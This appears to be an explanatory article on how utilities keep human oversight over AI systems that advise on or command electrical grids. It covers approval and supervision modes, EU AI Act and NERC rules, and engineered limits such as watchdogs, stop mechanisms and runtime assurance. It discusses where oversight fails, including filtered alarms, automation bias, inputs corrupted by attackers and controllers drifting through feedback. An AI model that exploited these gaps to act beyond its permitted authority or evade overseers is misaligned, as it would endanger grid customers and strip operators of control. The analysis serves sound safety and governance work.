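# Continuous human monitoring of AI systems that control the electrical grid

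## How a grid is run around the clock, and where AI now gives orders

An electrical grid is the network of power stations, high-voltage lines, substations and local cables that carries electricity from generators to customers. Trained system operators ("dispatchers" in most translations from Chinese) watch it from control rooms in shifts around the clock. They can order switching, raise or lower the output of power stations and, as a last resort, cut off some customers so that the rest keep their supply. Over the past few years, utilities have begun to use artificial intelligence in this work. Most of it gives advice, but some now sends commands to equipment. A utility that allows this has to decide whether the people on shift approve each command, watch and step in when something looks wrong, or only learn afterwards what happened.

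Part of the answer lies in how grids already work, because people never made the fastest decisions on them.

### Balance, and the layers that keep it

The wires store almost no energy, so generators have to supply at each instant what customers use plus what the lines lose as heat. Frequency shows whether they do. Large generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency: 50 hertz in Europe and China, 60 in North America. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes out of the spinning machines, which slow down. A surplus speeds them up. The swing equation gives the initial rate of change:

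df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the gap between supply and demand, S is the combined rating of the machines running, and H is their inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their rotation could supply their full rated output. If a 1-gigawatt power station fails on a 50-hertz grid with 40 gigawatts of machines running and an H of 4 seconds, frequency starts to fall by about 0.16 hertz per second. If nothing responded, it would take a little over six seconds to pass 49 hertz, where continental European grids start to disconnect customers automatically.

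Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through power electronics and usually add little inertia, so as their share grows, the same loss of generation makes grid frequency fall faster. Long Yun of China Southern Power Grid's control centre told an industry forum in Haikou that falling inertia was already making the grid harder to keep stable, according to the newspaper report *电力如何被调度？* (经济参考报, 2026).

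Several layers of control hold the balance, and they differ mainly in speed. Protective relays work in milliseconds. A relay measures current and voltage on a piece of equipment and trips a circuit breaker when it detects a fault, such as a short circuit. On a high-voltage line, the whole sequence usually takes about a tenth of a second. Engineers choose the relay's settings long beforehand, and no person takes part when the fault occurs.

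Over the next few seconds, governors, the speed controllers on individual generators, stop the fall by adjusting steam and water valves as frequency changes. A control-room program called automatic generation control then brings frequency back to normal. Every few seconds, it compares frequency and the flows to neighbouring grids with their planned values and sends selected power stations new output targets. Every few minutes (five in most organised US markets), a dispatch program recalculates the cheapest set of output levels that will meet forecast demand without overloading a line.

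System operators handle the remaining tasks, which take minutes to hours. They reroute power around weak spots, decide whether a line may come out of service for repair, call up reserves, and order power cuts as a last resort. According to *eGridGPT*, a 2024 technical report by Choi, Jain and colleagues at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, operators must pass an exam from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards. Those standards ran to 1,926 pages, and regional rules and company procedures bring the total to several thousand. Choi and colleagues argue that having to find the right passage during an emergency makes errors more likely. Much of the AI now entering control rooms is intended for this kind of work.

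Local networks have their own automatic layers. On 6 September 2026, a fault struck a 10-kilovolt line in Shaoxing, in China's Zhejiang province. *开关拒动仍能自动隔离 浙江配网“自愈”能力再升级* (朱 and 钱, 2026) reports that the utility's automation tried to isolate the fault by remote control, but a switch jammed, so the program widened the isolated zone until it had cut off the fault. Earlier versions would have stopped at the jammed switch and waited for a crew. The utility described a set of escalation rules, not a learned model.

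Equipment has therefore long acted on the grid unattended, and this is mostly uncontroversial. AI differs because it often makes decisions that operators used to make, and because its behaviour is harder for engineers to predict. They can test a relay against a page of settings, but a neural network's behaviour comes from its training, so there is no such page to test it against.

### From the substation to the screen and back

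Suppose the current in a power line rises on a hot afternoon. A current transformer in the substation scales it from hundreds of amperes down to a few. A remote terminal unit (RTU), which links the equipment to the control room, converts the signal to a number and sends it over the utility's communications network. In the control room, the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects the reading, typically every few seconds, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a limit. Engineers call these systems operational technology (OT), meaning computers and devices that measure and control physical equipment, to distinguish them from office computing.

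The number is not yet trustworthy. Instruments drift, links drop out, and two readings from slightly different moments disagree. The state estimator is the program that turns these imperfect measurements into one consistent picture of the grid. It searches for the set of voltages and phase angles, x, that best fits all the readings together, usually by minimising

J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) the value that circuit laws would produce if the grid were in state x, and σᵢ the usual error of that instrument. A good meter thus counts for more than a poor one. If a reading still lies far from its calculated value after the fit, the program can reject it as bad data.

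The energy management system (EMS), the control room's main software, then displays the estimated state and simulates failures by removing one line or generator at a time from its model and recalculating the flows. These simulations check the grid against a standard engineers call N-1, under which the grid should survive the loss of any single major component. The operator's screen now shows the hot line with its load and, perhaps, a warning that it would be overloaded if its neighbour failed.

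The operator decides to open a breaker to shift some of the flow. In a common arrangement, the operator first selects the breaker on the screen, then confirms the command after the RTU reports which device it has armed. The RTU energises the breaker's trip coil, the contacts part, and an auxiliary switch signals the new position back along the same route. A careful operator also checks that the current falls to zero, since a position switch can stick.

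In this loop, AI can sort the alarms, draft the switching plan, or take the operator's place at the select-and-confirm step.

### Four degrees of authority

In advisory mode, the software cannot send commands to the equipment. A person reads its output and decides whether to give an order through the ordinary channels. In approval mode, often called human in the loop, the AI proposes an action and a person must agree before anything happens. In supervision mode, or human on the loop, the AI acts while a person watches and can stop it. The AI can also act with nobody watching, in which case people find out what it did from logs, alarms or complaints.

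The same product can have different degrees of authority for different jobs, and headlines are a poor guide to how much it has. Chinese newspapers, for example, have called software that only drafts plans an "AI dispatcher".

### Advice, the common case

Plant and line owners must ask the California Independent System Operator (California ISO) before they take equipment out of service, and someone must check that the requests do not conflict. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan described a planned pilot in which a language-model assistant would flag odd requests and suggest next steps. They promised that human operators would still make the final decision.

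By the summer of 2026, the California ISO had software agents in production to review requests it receives as reliability coordinator for much of the western United States. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that more than 500 new generation requests and 200 transmission requests arrive each day, amounting to roughly 40 hours of work for the ISO's teams. Each night the agents now go through the next day's 500-odd requests in under eight minutes, and human reviewers see the evidence and decide.

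Khuhro works for OATI, the company that sells the system. The figures measure speed, but the serious error here would be for the nightly report to miss a dangerous combination of outages. When someone at the conference panel Khuhro describes asked about missed events, the panel's answer was to benchmark against older methods and keep people as a second line of defence. That is reasonable, but it relies on the reviewer to catch gaps in a report meant to spare them from going through 500 requests by hand.

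The best-known AI assistants in American grid research are further from controlling live equipment. In eGridGPT, a design described in Choi and colleagues' 2024 report, a language model consults procedures, suggests actions and tests them on a digital twin, a physics-based simulation of the grid. The operator then decides, because the software is not legally accountable and cannot carry out its own suggestions. The report's results are for a clerical task, matching equipment names between the EMS and the models that planners use. By June 2026 the project had an alarm dashboard running on local computers, which its engineering lead presented in *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026).

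GridMind, a system from Argonne National Laboratory, coordinates several AI agents that schedule generation or simulate storm damage. *GridMind* reports consistently correct results with several commercial language models, but only on standard test grids, not on a working one. The numbers come from established engineering tools, which limits the damage a language model could do by inventing an answer.

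EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, takes a similar precaution with an assistant that answers plain-English questions about alarms. According to EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), the design keeps operational data separate from the language model. The latest version has begun to suggest basic actions.

Chinese utilities have gone further in putting AI advisers on live shifts. In Jiaxing, south of Shanghai, the local utility developed Qihang, which it calls a virtual chief dispatcher. China Daily reports that on 30 July 2025, hours after a typhoon came ashore, duty operator Cai Yunjie handled a tripped line with its help. Qihang detects anomalies, drafts switching orders at a click, telephones people with a synthetic voice and sends out work orders automatically. The calls and work orders go slightly beyond advice because the software issues them itself, but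 they go to staff and do not operate breakers. In a pilot in nearby Pinghu, the utility reported 30 percent less time spent looking up information and a gain of more than 40 percent in the efficiency of critical operations.

Hangzhou's assistant, Guangqing, covers a much larger network of 505 substations and 9,517 lines. 张, 张 and 张 (2026) watched it in use on 6 August 2026, the city's twenty-fourth hot day in a row, for *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员*. A 220-kilovolt substation was at risk of heavy loading. The shift leader, Mo Yajun, typed in the problem and got back a load map and a plan for moving demand to other circuits, and the operators based their orders on that plan. Mo estimated that this saved at least half an hour. The utility, 国网浙江电力, later reported in *从30分钟压降至2分钟， AI让电网更智慧* (2026) that the time needed for a risk analysis fell from 30 minutes to 2, and the time needed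 to plan a load shift between transformers fell from 15 minutes to 2.

On the Yalong River in Sichuan, a model released on 16 July 2026 forecasts river flow up to 60 days ahead and drafts generation plans for a group of hydro, wind and solar stations. Its technical lead, Zhou Yu, told 新华社 (*给千万千瓦级清洁能源基地配上AI“指挥官”*, 2026) that the model does the calculations and professional staff make the final decision.

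None of these accounts reports how often operators rejected or corrected the software's proposals, which would be the most informative figure about the human role. The reported time savings would be much the same whether a shift accepted every plan in two minutes or caught a bad plan each week.

### Approval in Xiong'an, and a harder case in Shenzhen

Xiong'an, the new city southwest of Beijing, has the clearest example of approval mode. Its grid agent entered trial operation in February 2026. 李 (2026) reports in *雄安有个“电力智能管家”* that every instruction must pass a safety check, get a person's confirmation and leave a complete log. In a simulated failure of several lines at once, the agent scored alternative plans by the number of switches involved, the loading of the lines and the effect on protection, then recommended one. An operator said it can produce such a plan within a minute, while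 older methods might take hours. The utility said the agent had handled more than 20 abnormal events by late July. 李 does not break these down, so it is unclear how many involved a serious decision.

Shenzhen's system, Lingxi, is harder to classify. Local-network operators there face 20,000 to 30,000 alarm signals a day. 科技日报's *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026) reports that Lingxi has cut the alarms a single operator must watch from about 750 a day to fewer than 50. Lingxi also checks switching orders in ten-odd seconds, which took a person about 30 minutes.

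An alarm filter determines which signals the operator sees, even though it is nominally advisory because it sends no commands. If it drops a critical signal, the operator won't know there is a decision to overrule.

In 2026 Lingxi also began helping with "self-healing", the automatic restoration of supply after a fault. Successful restorations of 10-kilovolt equipment now take 1.5 minutes on average, which the utility calls a 95 percent improvement over manual work. That speed is consistent with a largely automatic process, but 科技日报 does not say whether a person approves the switching, or how much the process depends on Lingxi rather than on older rule-based automation of the kind that worked in Shaoxing.

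### Where the software issues the command

Xinchang is a hilly county in Zhejiang with many small solar installations. When they produce more power than the county uses, the excess flows from the local network into the higher-voltage grid. This can disturb voltages and overload equipment designed for flow in the other direction. State Grid's Zhejiang company is piloting an agent there that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score.

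Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that the agent ordered hydropower units to halt on 12 June 2026, as temperatures and solar output rose. It also automatically adjusted the operating mode of two 35-kilovolt lines and three 10-kilovolt lines, and the reverse flow stopped.

These are local voltages, far below the 220 kilovolts of the Hangzhou substation, and a mistake at that level would ordinarily affect towns rather than a province. Still, the AI agent is changing the state of generators and lines, which goes well beyond giving advice.

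The reported gains are a solar forecast accuracy of 97.2 percent and a year-on-year rise of about 32 percent in the rate at which the area uses its renewable output. Neither figure isolates the effect of the agent's control decisions. The first measures prediction, and the second also reflects changes in weather, demand and equipment. Hydropower is renewable too, so the benefit of halting it depends on whether the stations could store the water or had to spill it, which Xinhua Silk Road does not report.

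The account does not mention whether an operator approved the commands, whether anyone was watching, or who could have stopped them and how. It also omits the number of hydropower units, any limits on what the agent may control, and any plan for what happens if it fails. The word "instantly" suggests that nobody stopped to deliberate, but it would also fit a quick click of approval. On the public evidence, Xinchang could belong in approval mode, in supervision mode or beyond both.

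CGTN's *China commissions first smart unmanned control system* (2025) reported on 9 December 2025 the claim by Huaneng, a large Chinese generating company, that a new control system at a gas-fired power station in Shanghai runs the units from start-up and grid connection through load changes to shutdown "without any human intervention". The company says all key operating parameters stayed within requirements during the test run.

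The case differs from Xinchang in two ways. First, a power station is a single, self-contained machine, and control rooms outside it still decide how much power the grid needs. Second, "without intervention" means only that people did not step in, and they may still have been sitting at the screens. If they were, the plant runs in supervision mode and its record so far is uneventful.

As of early December 2026, published accounts show AI advising on large city and regional networks, proposing actions for humans to confirm in Xiong'an, and commanding equipment at county scale and inside a power station. Official policy in China favours more such use. The National Energy Administration published a first batch of 51 high-value uses of AI in energy in May (卢 and 戴, 2026, *我国发布首个水风光一体化智慧运营大模型*) and a list of 93 on 1 December. The December list includes a control hub for very large city grids,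 which is to cover perception, decision and control (徐 and 张, 2026, *国网浙江电力6个项目入选国家能源局“人工智能+”能源试点项目清单*). The project has not yet developed the system, and the description does not specify what authority the system will have.

### What holds wider use back

Gao Hongchao, who works on China's national research project on virtual power plants (groups of small generators, batteries and flexible customers that a utility can call on together), told Dialogue Earth (*How far can AI improve China's power grid?*) that current law cannot assign responsibility when an AI tool makes an error. Because the power system puts reliability first, Gao said, this rules out full use of AI for dispatch, so AI mostly assists. Choi and colleagues gave the same reason for keeping a person in eGridGPT's final step. The law can hold a person who signs off responsible, regardless of how much that person adds to safety.

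In the United States, one expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities would be unable to trace afterwards what information an AI system had used, what action it had taken and why. After an ordinary switching error, investigators can compare the operator's order with the SCADA record. With a language model, they would also need the exact data and documents it was given and the model version. Xiong'an's complete log and the California system's citations partly meet this need, and EPRI has made decision auditing a design aim for its grid-study assistant. The reason for an AI system's action is harder to recover, because a model's explanation of its own output may not match the process that produced it.

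Chen Deliang, a climate scientist, has praised the Yalong model, but he argued in 经济参考报's *迎峰度夏迎来“AI调度员” “AI+能源”加速落地应用* (2026) that AI in dispatch cannot remain a black box and must show where the risks lie and which factors were decisive. US utility managers in T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* want similar explanations even in equipment inspection. Before they send a crew, they want to know why software flagged a defect.

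Data is another obstacle. Choi's 2026 slides note that confidentiality agreements keep grid data from the people who would train models on it. They also list as a hurdle extreme cases that a model never met in training, which is the more worrying problem. At the Haikou forum Li Qizhao, a vice-president of Huaneng, said that more than 70 percent of the world's power cuts in the past five years had involved extreme conditions. If that is right, an AI controller has the least to learn from for the hours when a grid most needs good decisions, and months of smooth running in ordinary weather are little evidence of how it would perform then.

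Some of the doubts would remain however good the software was. Zhang Shuwei, an economist at the Draworld Centre, a think-tank, told Dialogue Earth that if demand is 1,000 and supply is 800, somebody must still make a value judgement about who goes without the missing 200, even with AI. Anders Hove of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies added that long-term contracts fix most power transfers between Chinese provinces far in advance, so a better forecast often cannot change them.

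People in the Chinese industry expect "AI assists, people decide" to last for a considerable time, according to 经济参考报's July report. But that arrangement is under pressure because operators can't approve a separate command for every small device on the grid. By September 2026, the five provinces of China's southern grid had about 87 gigawatts of small-scale solar, along with batteries, car chargers and buildings that can vary their demand. In the plan that the southern grid's control centre and its partners presented at Haikou, local control centres carry out market results under preset strategies and deal with whatever goes wrong, which already looks more like supervision than approval of each command.

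*新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架* (朱, 2026) describes a proposal by researchers at South China University of Technology and elsewhere to give AI agents control of dispatch in stages. They would start with specialised agents for tasks that overload operators, such as forecasting and fault analysis, then link agents across several control desks, and only later let a hierarchy of agents run dispatch from end to end, with people supervising throughout. The software would gain more authority only after it had performed well in lower-risk work.

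## Three views of where people should stand

Almost everyone who writes about AI in grid control agrees that a person must answer for what the software does, but they disagree about when that person should act. Some want approval mode for every action that matters, and others would accept supervision mode if staff are on watch. A third group, mostly engineers, doubts that watching will catch much and would put the effort into limiting beforehand what the software can do. Few writers hold one position for every task, and the same document often recommends approval for one job and automatic control for another.

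### Approval before anything moves

North American institutions have mostly started from approval mode. In a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC wanted the system operator to have the final input. The paper is two years old, and NERC's white papers and guidelines, unlike its reliability standards, do not bind utilities. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, took a similar position a year later. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning as decision support that gives operators recommendations so they can decide faster.

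The most detailed official case is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of operational technology without a human in the loop. An AI system's recommendations can go through the utility's ordinary process for approving changes, but if the system acts on equipment directly, trouble can spread before operators know of it. The agencies also say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions, because they can invent plausible falsehoods.

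The document's disclaimer states that all of this is voluntary, and the word "limit" allows exceptions. The agencies' list of established and potential uses of AI includes small pre-trained models inside local controllers that balance load or hold a known safe state, actions that nobody could approve one at a time.

One argument for approval is that a mistake by the software can't affect the grid until somebody confirms the command. The operator may also know things that aren't in any database, such as that a crew has started work early or that a particular breaker stuck last month. The agencies add that involvement in decisions keeps people trained, which is critical in an emergency. Approval also does little harm where the work is slow anyway. For example, an operator can spend five minutes reviewing a switching plan for tomorrow's repair without making the plan worse.

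In Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, Tom Alrich, who comments on security standards for the North American grid, takes the stricter position that an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the high-voltage grid. Alrich argues that nobody can establish in advance that a language model will never invent an emergency and de-energise a line, because nobody can read the relationships it has learned. When a model does go wrong, Alrich adds, the supplier cannot trace the fault and remove it for good, only add a control against that particular misbehaviour. Alrich does not object to AI advising an authorised person, provided the person does not follow the advice blindly.

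Alrich also asks too much in writing that the grid needs complete certainty. Relays misoperate and people open the wrong breaker, and grids follow the N-1 standard because engineers expect such failures. Alrich's point about repair is stronger. When a bad setting makes a relay trip wrongly, engineers can find and correct the setting. With a large model, they can retrain and retest, but they can't be sure that the problem won't return in a slightly different form. That is a good reason not to let a language model control breakers, but a weaker reason to refuse a narrow controller that does one task on one piece of network, since engineers can test such a controller across much of its range.

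Approval adds safety only if the person checks the proposal. In a small study from outside the power industry, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often went through every test in turn, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Grading errors are much less serious than blackouts, so the result is only suggestive for control rooms. But an operator in approval mode has a similar problem when software produces in two minutes a plan that used to take half an hour. The operator can either rework the plan, losing most of the time saved, or accept much of it without checking.

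### Supervision by a staffed watch

Supervision mode partly addresses that problem of volume, which grows as small solar plants, batteries and car chargers multiply. Many of the commands these devices need are trivial on their own, so the people on watch monitor the whole system rather than each command.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, offer criteria for when this is acceptable. They say a utility should choose the arrangement for each task according to its complexity, the harm an error could do, the time available, the load on the people and the applicable rules. They write about critical infrastructure in general, with special attention to robots and drones, and they argue from earlier research and standards without testing anything on a grid.

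| Arrangement | Suggested uses | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts without routine human involvement | Millisecond load balancing; stopping a cascade of failures | People are physically too slow, and proven safeguards stand behind the AI |
| Supervision mode | Steady operation; predictive maintenance | The system is stable, but a person can take over if the AI misreads the equipment |
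| Approval mode | Restoring service; reconfiguring the network | An error could do major physical, social or environmental harm |
| People in command | Large failures, cyberwarfare, disaster recovery | Exceptional trade-offs need political, legal and ethical accountability |

By this scheme an agent that changes how power lines operate, as the one in Xinchang did, would probably need approval.

The table is based on what AI systems and people each do well. AI systems handle variation that resembles their training data, but they do badly in a crisis unlike anything in it, when they may freeze, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. People can interpret an unfamiliar situation and improvise, so it makes sense to let the software run the grid in ordinary hours and keep human judgement for the exceptions. Sharma and Pursiainen think people need more than a simple override. They draw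 on ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 international specification on the controllability of AI systems, and conclude that more autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time.

Under this plan, the hardest moments fall to someone who has had little to do until then. The table in the original paper describes the supervisor's role as passive, and the paper acknowledges that stress and information overload narrow people's attention in a crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen propose simulation training, exercises and operator experience as the remedy. These would surely help, but the paper has no evidence on how much, and research on attention gives reason to worry.

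Defenders of supervision can reply by specifying what makes it effective. Faas and colleagues summarise an argument by Sterz and colleagues that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

The overseer needs causal power, which is the ability to intervene. In a control room, this requires a stop command that does not depend on the software it is meant to stop. The stop must also leave the grid in a safe state. If an agent has opened one line and is about to close another, halting it between the two steps may be worse than letting it finish.

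Epistemic access is enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know how to reduce it. Even an operator with years of experience may lack it if they see only the alarms that an AI filter lets through.

Self-control means that overseers are in charge of their own actions, which fatigue or drink can prevent. The last condition, fitting intentions, means that overseers want to do the job properly. A utility can unintentionally undermine this. If managers question every unnecessary stop and never mention the useful ones, a sensible operator learns to wait a little longer before stopping the system.

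All four conditions are necessary, so a utility that meets only three of them does not have an effective overseer. Having a person on duty overnight does not by itself meet any of them.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make the test more practical by asking whether oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They divide the work among people who intervene in real time, developers who study the system's behaviour over weeks, and compliance staff who enforce the rules. This division is useful for a grid because an engineer who reviews a month of commands may find a drift that a lone operator with a stop button could not see in any single command. Gaube, Langer and colleagues also warn that some oversight may not be humanly possible, and that a badly designed arrangement creates an illusion of control, in which people carry the responsibility without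 the means to prevent harm.

Utilities also need a way to decide when software is ready to move from approval to supervision. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory report for the US Department of Energy, recommends introducing AI in stages. The AI first runs for some months in "shadow mode", making suggestions alongside the operators without affecting operations. Operators then decide whether to approve each of its proposals. Specific functions run by themselves only after the system has met clear criteria, such as 99 percent of its recommendations proving correct in a pilot.

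That figure is only an illustration, but it shows how hard the decision is. At 200 commands a day, 99 percent accuracy means an average of two wrong commands a day, and the percentage does not measure whether they were harmless. Proving a much better rate takes a long time. If software makes n independent recommendations without an error, we can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. A claim of 99 percent accuracy would therefore need about 300 faultless recommendations, and a claim of 99.99 percent would need about 30,000. The result also holds only for conditions like those of the trial, and a pilot may well end before a major storm occurs.

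### Engineered limits and withheld powers

Functional-safety engineers work on the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly when something goes wrong. In process industries such as chemicals, they often estimate how frequently each safeguard would fail when needed, then multiply:

F = f × P₁ × P₂

Here f is how often a dangerous event starts, P₁ and P₂ are the chances that each of two safeguards fails to stop it, and F is how often harm results. A common assumption is that an operator will fail to respond correctly to an alarm about one time in ten, even with adequate time. A well-designed automatic shutdown can fail less than one time in a hundred. Suppose an AI controller sent one dangerous command a year. With only the operator to stop it, harm would follow about once in ten years. With an automatic limit behind the operator that failed one time in a hundred, harm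 would follow about once in a thousand years.

The numbers come from process plants, not grid control rooms, and multiplying them is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Still, the numbers help explain why these engineers would usually rather add a simple automatic limit than a second person to keep watch.

Standards bodies have extended this approach to AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that Sharma and Pursiainen discuss, covers the use of non-AI safety functions for equipment that an AI system controls. In one version, called runtime assurance, a simple, verified program checks each command from a complex controller and takes over when a command would cross safe limits.

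Idaho National Laboratory has what it calls a consequence-driven method for deciding where such protection matters most. An ordinary risk assessment covers both how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. There is little history from which to estimate how likely AI is to fail on the grid, so Stewart and colleagues concentrate on the damage. They take an application and suppose that its AI has failed or that an attacker has corrupted it in one of ten known ways. They then assess the consequences against nine criteria, including how many customers would lose power and for how long, whether anyone could be hurt, what it would cost, whether the equipment could return to service quickly, and whether staff could still reason about the system.

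Predictive maintenance ranked lowest in their example. If false sensor data causes a wrong prediction, crews replace a part too early or miss a warning. Fault location ranked moderate to high. Autonomous real-time control, including protection, ranked highest because corrupted frequency or phase-angle readings could make it split the grid or reclose a breaker that should stay open.

One failure they describe comes from the human supervisors. If a controller learns from operators' feedback, and operators keep damping the brief swings that follow a disturbance, the model may gradually move away from the more robust configurations, even though each correction could look sensible to the person making it. Approval and supervision are both based on the assumption that human intervention makes the system safer, which is not guaranteed when the controller keeps learning.

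The rankings are expert judgements, not measurements, and Stewart and colleagues say that the same use could rank differently at another utility. They also rated the consequences of not using AI as high for fault detection, since manual methods may not keep up during widespread outages, but only moderate for autonomous grid control. Together, the two sets of ratings suggest that a cautious utility should be quicker to adopt AI that finds faults than AI that operates the grid by itself.

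The recommended controls follow from the rankings. Every system should have a manual override. If the AI reports low confidence or its outputs leave their expected range, control should pass to people or to a conservative rule-based backup. A separate "watchdog" program should track the AI's input data and processing time. No AI agent should have sole responsibility for a critical function.

The laboratory's *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) turns much of this into questions for utilities. One is which mechanism returns the system to a known safe state, and the workbook notes that falling back to rule-based operation may be better than halting. This is especially important on a grid because something must keep sending output targets after the AI gives up control, whereas a factory press is safe once it stops.

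Limits of this kind restrict how the AI uses the powers it has, but perhaps it should never receive some powers at all. An operator can usually reclose a wrongly opened breaker within minutes. If a controller has overwritten a remote terminal unit's software or changed its access rights, operators may be unable to send the next command, and a crew has to drive to the substation. One of the laboratory's nine criteria is whether staff can reinstate the equipment quickly or must replace it because they can no longer trust it. This suggests denying an AI controller the credentials for any change that nobody can undo from the control room, so that safety depends less on somebody noticing such a change in time.

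CISA and its partner agencies recommend something similar for network design. They prefer designs that push data out of the operational technology network for the AI to use, without giving the AI a standing route back in. An AI system with no route in cannot operate a breaker, whatever it has learned. This also prevents it from acting as a controller, so the advice suits forecasting and maintenance better than dispatch.

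The main weakness of engineered limits is that they cover only the dangers engineers have thought of. A long series of commands may leave the grid exposed even if each command is acceptable by itself. Several AI controllers may also respond to the same signal at once, and Stewart and colleagues list synchronised responses that destabilise frequency or voltage among the operational risks. A limit on one device would not detect that. Sharma and Pursiainen want a person available for such surprises.

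Limits still require human judgement. In high winds and drought, Californian utilities sometimes cut off customers so that their lines cannot start a wildfire. Stewart and colleagues would have automated systems put safety before continued supply in the same way. Someone then has to decide, perhaps a year ahead, how much wind justifies cutting power to how many houses. That person has more time than an operator and can consult more people, but knows less about conditions on the day the rule will apply. The laboratory still wants people to approve high-impact actions that the AI proposes, but it would not rely on them alone.

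### What the law demands

The European Union has the most specific rules. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk.

Article 14 concerns design and applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the context and the system's autonomy.

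Article 14 does not require a person to approve each command. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation, and that suitable measures can include built-in constraints that the system cannot override. Gaube and colleagues describe Article 14 as a way to reduce the risk that remains after technical safeguards are in place. On that reading, a utility could not omit the safeguards on the grounds that its operators watch the system closely.

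Article 26 covers the deployer, which here is the utility. The utility must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and retain the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. A utility can suspend a dispatch controller only if it has another way to dispatch power, so Article 26 in effect requires a working fallback.

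Neither article specifies how many people are needed or whether somebody must watch at all hours. A regulator could argue that effective oversight of a system that never stops requires constant human monitoring.

It is also uncertain whether a dispatch agent is high-risk. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes AI systems intended as "safety components" in the supply of electricity. The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

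An agent that commands high-voltage equipment seems to meet the second part of that definition easily, because a bad command could damage transformers or black out a hospital. But one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, limits the safety components of infrastructure to those that directly protect the infrastructure or the people around it and that the infrastructure does not need to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. A program that tells power stations how much to produce does not fit that description, since a grid cannot run unless something does that job. A strict reading of the recital would therefore exclude the main controller but include a simple alarm beside it.

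Recitals help courts to interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so the broader definition has the better claim. The answer may still depend on what the particular agent does:

- An agent that cuts off customers or relieves overloaded lines in an emergency performs a safety function, and should count on either reading.
- An agent that only calculates the cheapest schedule, with a separate program rejecting anything unsafe, is a weaker case. Its provider could argue that a failure would cost money without endangering anyone.
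- An alarm filter might escape through Article 6, which exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks and do not materially influence decisions. That would be a hard argument to make for a filter that determines what an operator sees.

If independent limits make the failures of an AI controller such as the scheduling agent harmless, the controller may no longer be classed as high-risk, and the duty of human oversight would then no longer apply. Engineers who trust limits more than vigilance would accept that, but people who worry about unforeseen failures would object.

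No court has yet had to choose between these readings, because the duties have not begun. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The 2024 text also exempts most systems already in service when the duties begin, until someone significantly changes their design. If the cutoff for that exemption also moves to the new date, a utility that installs an agent in 2027 could run it for years without these duties.

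The binding reliability standards in the United States do not appear to address AI as a controller. Alrich writes in Energy Central that NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards, which cover security, contain nothing for or against AI because NERC drafted nearly all of them before generative AI became important. The CIP standards apply to systems that could affect the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes, so an AI system that sends breaker commands would have to satisfy rules on matters such as access and monitoring, while one that only advises an operator would not. The standards do not cover how either system reaches its decisions.

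Other NERC standards require the organisations that run the high-voltage grid to staff their real-time desks with certified system operators. The standards do not require those operators to approve each command, and automatic generation control has sent commands without approval for decades.

NERC's more recent work on AI has mainly concerned data centres and other very large electricity customers. Its May 2026 guideline on these customers, which the law firm Morgan Lewis describes in *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026), is also voluntary. Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector and expected standards to lag behind its adoption. They add that smaller utilities, which face less regulation, have often been quicker to move to cloud computing and may do the same with AI, in which case voluntary advice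 would matter most to the companies with the fewest specialists to carry it out.

States can act separately. New York has turned to an audit of how its utilities use AI. An audit can provide useful information about which systems a utility runs and how much authority they have, but it does not by itself establish who must approve a command.

### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much an outage matters compared with a fire. But much of the disagreement would shrink if people knew the answers to a few factual questions.

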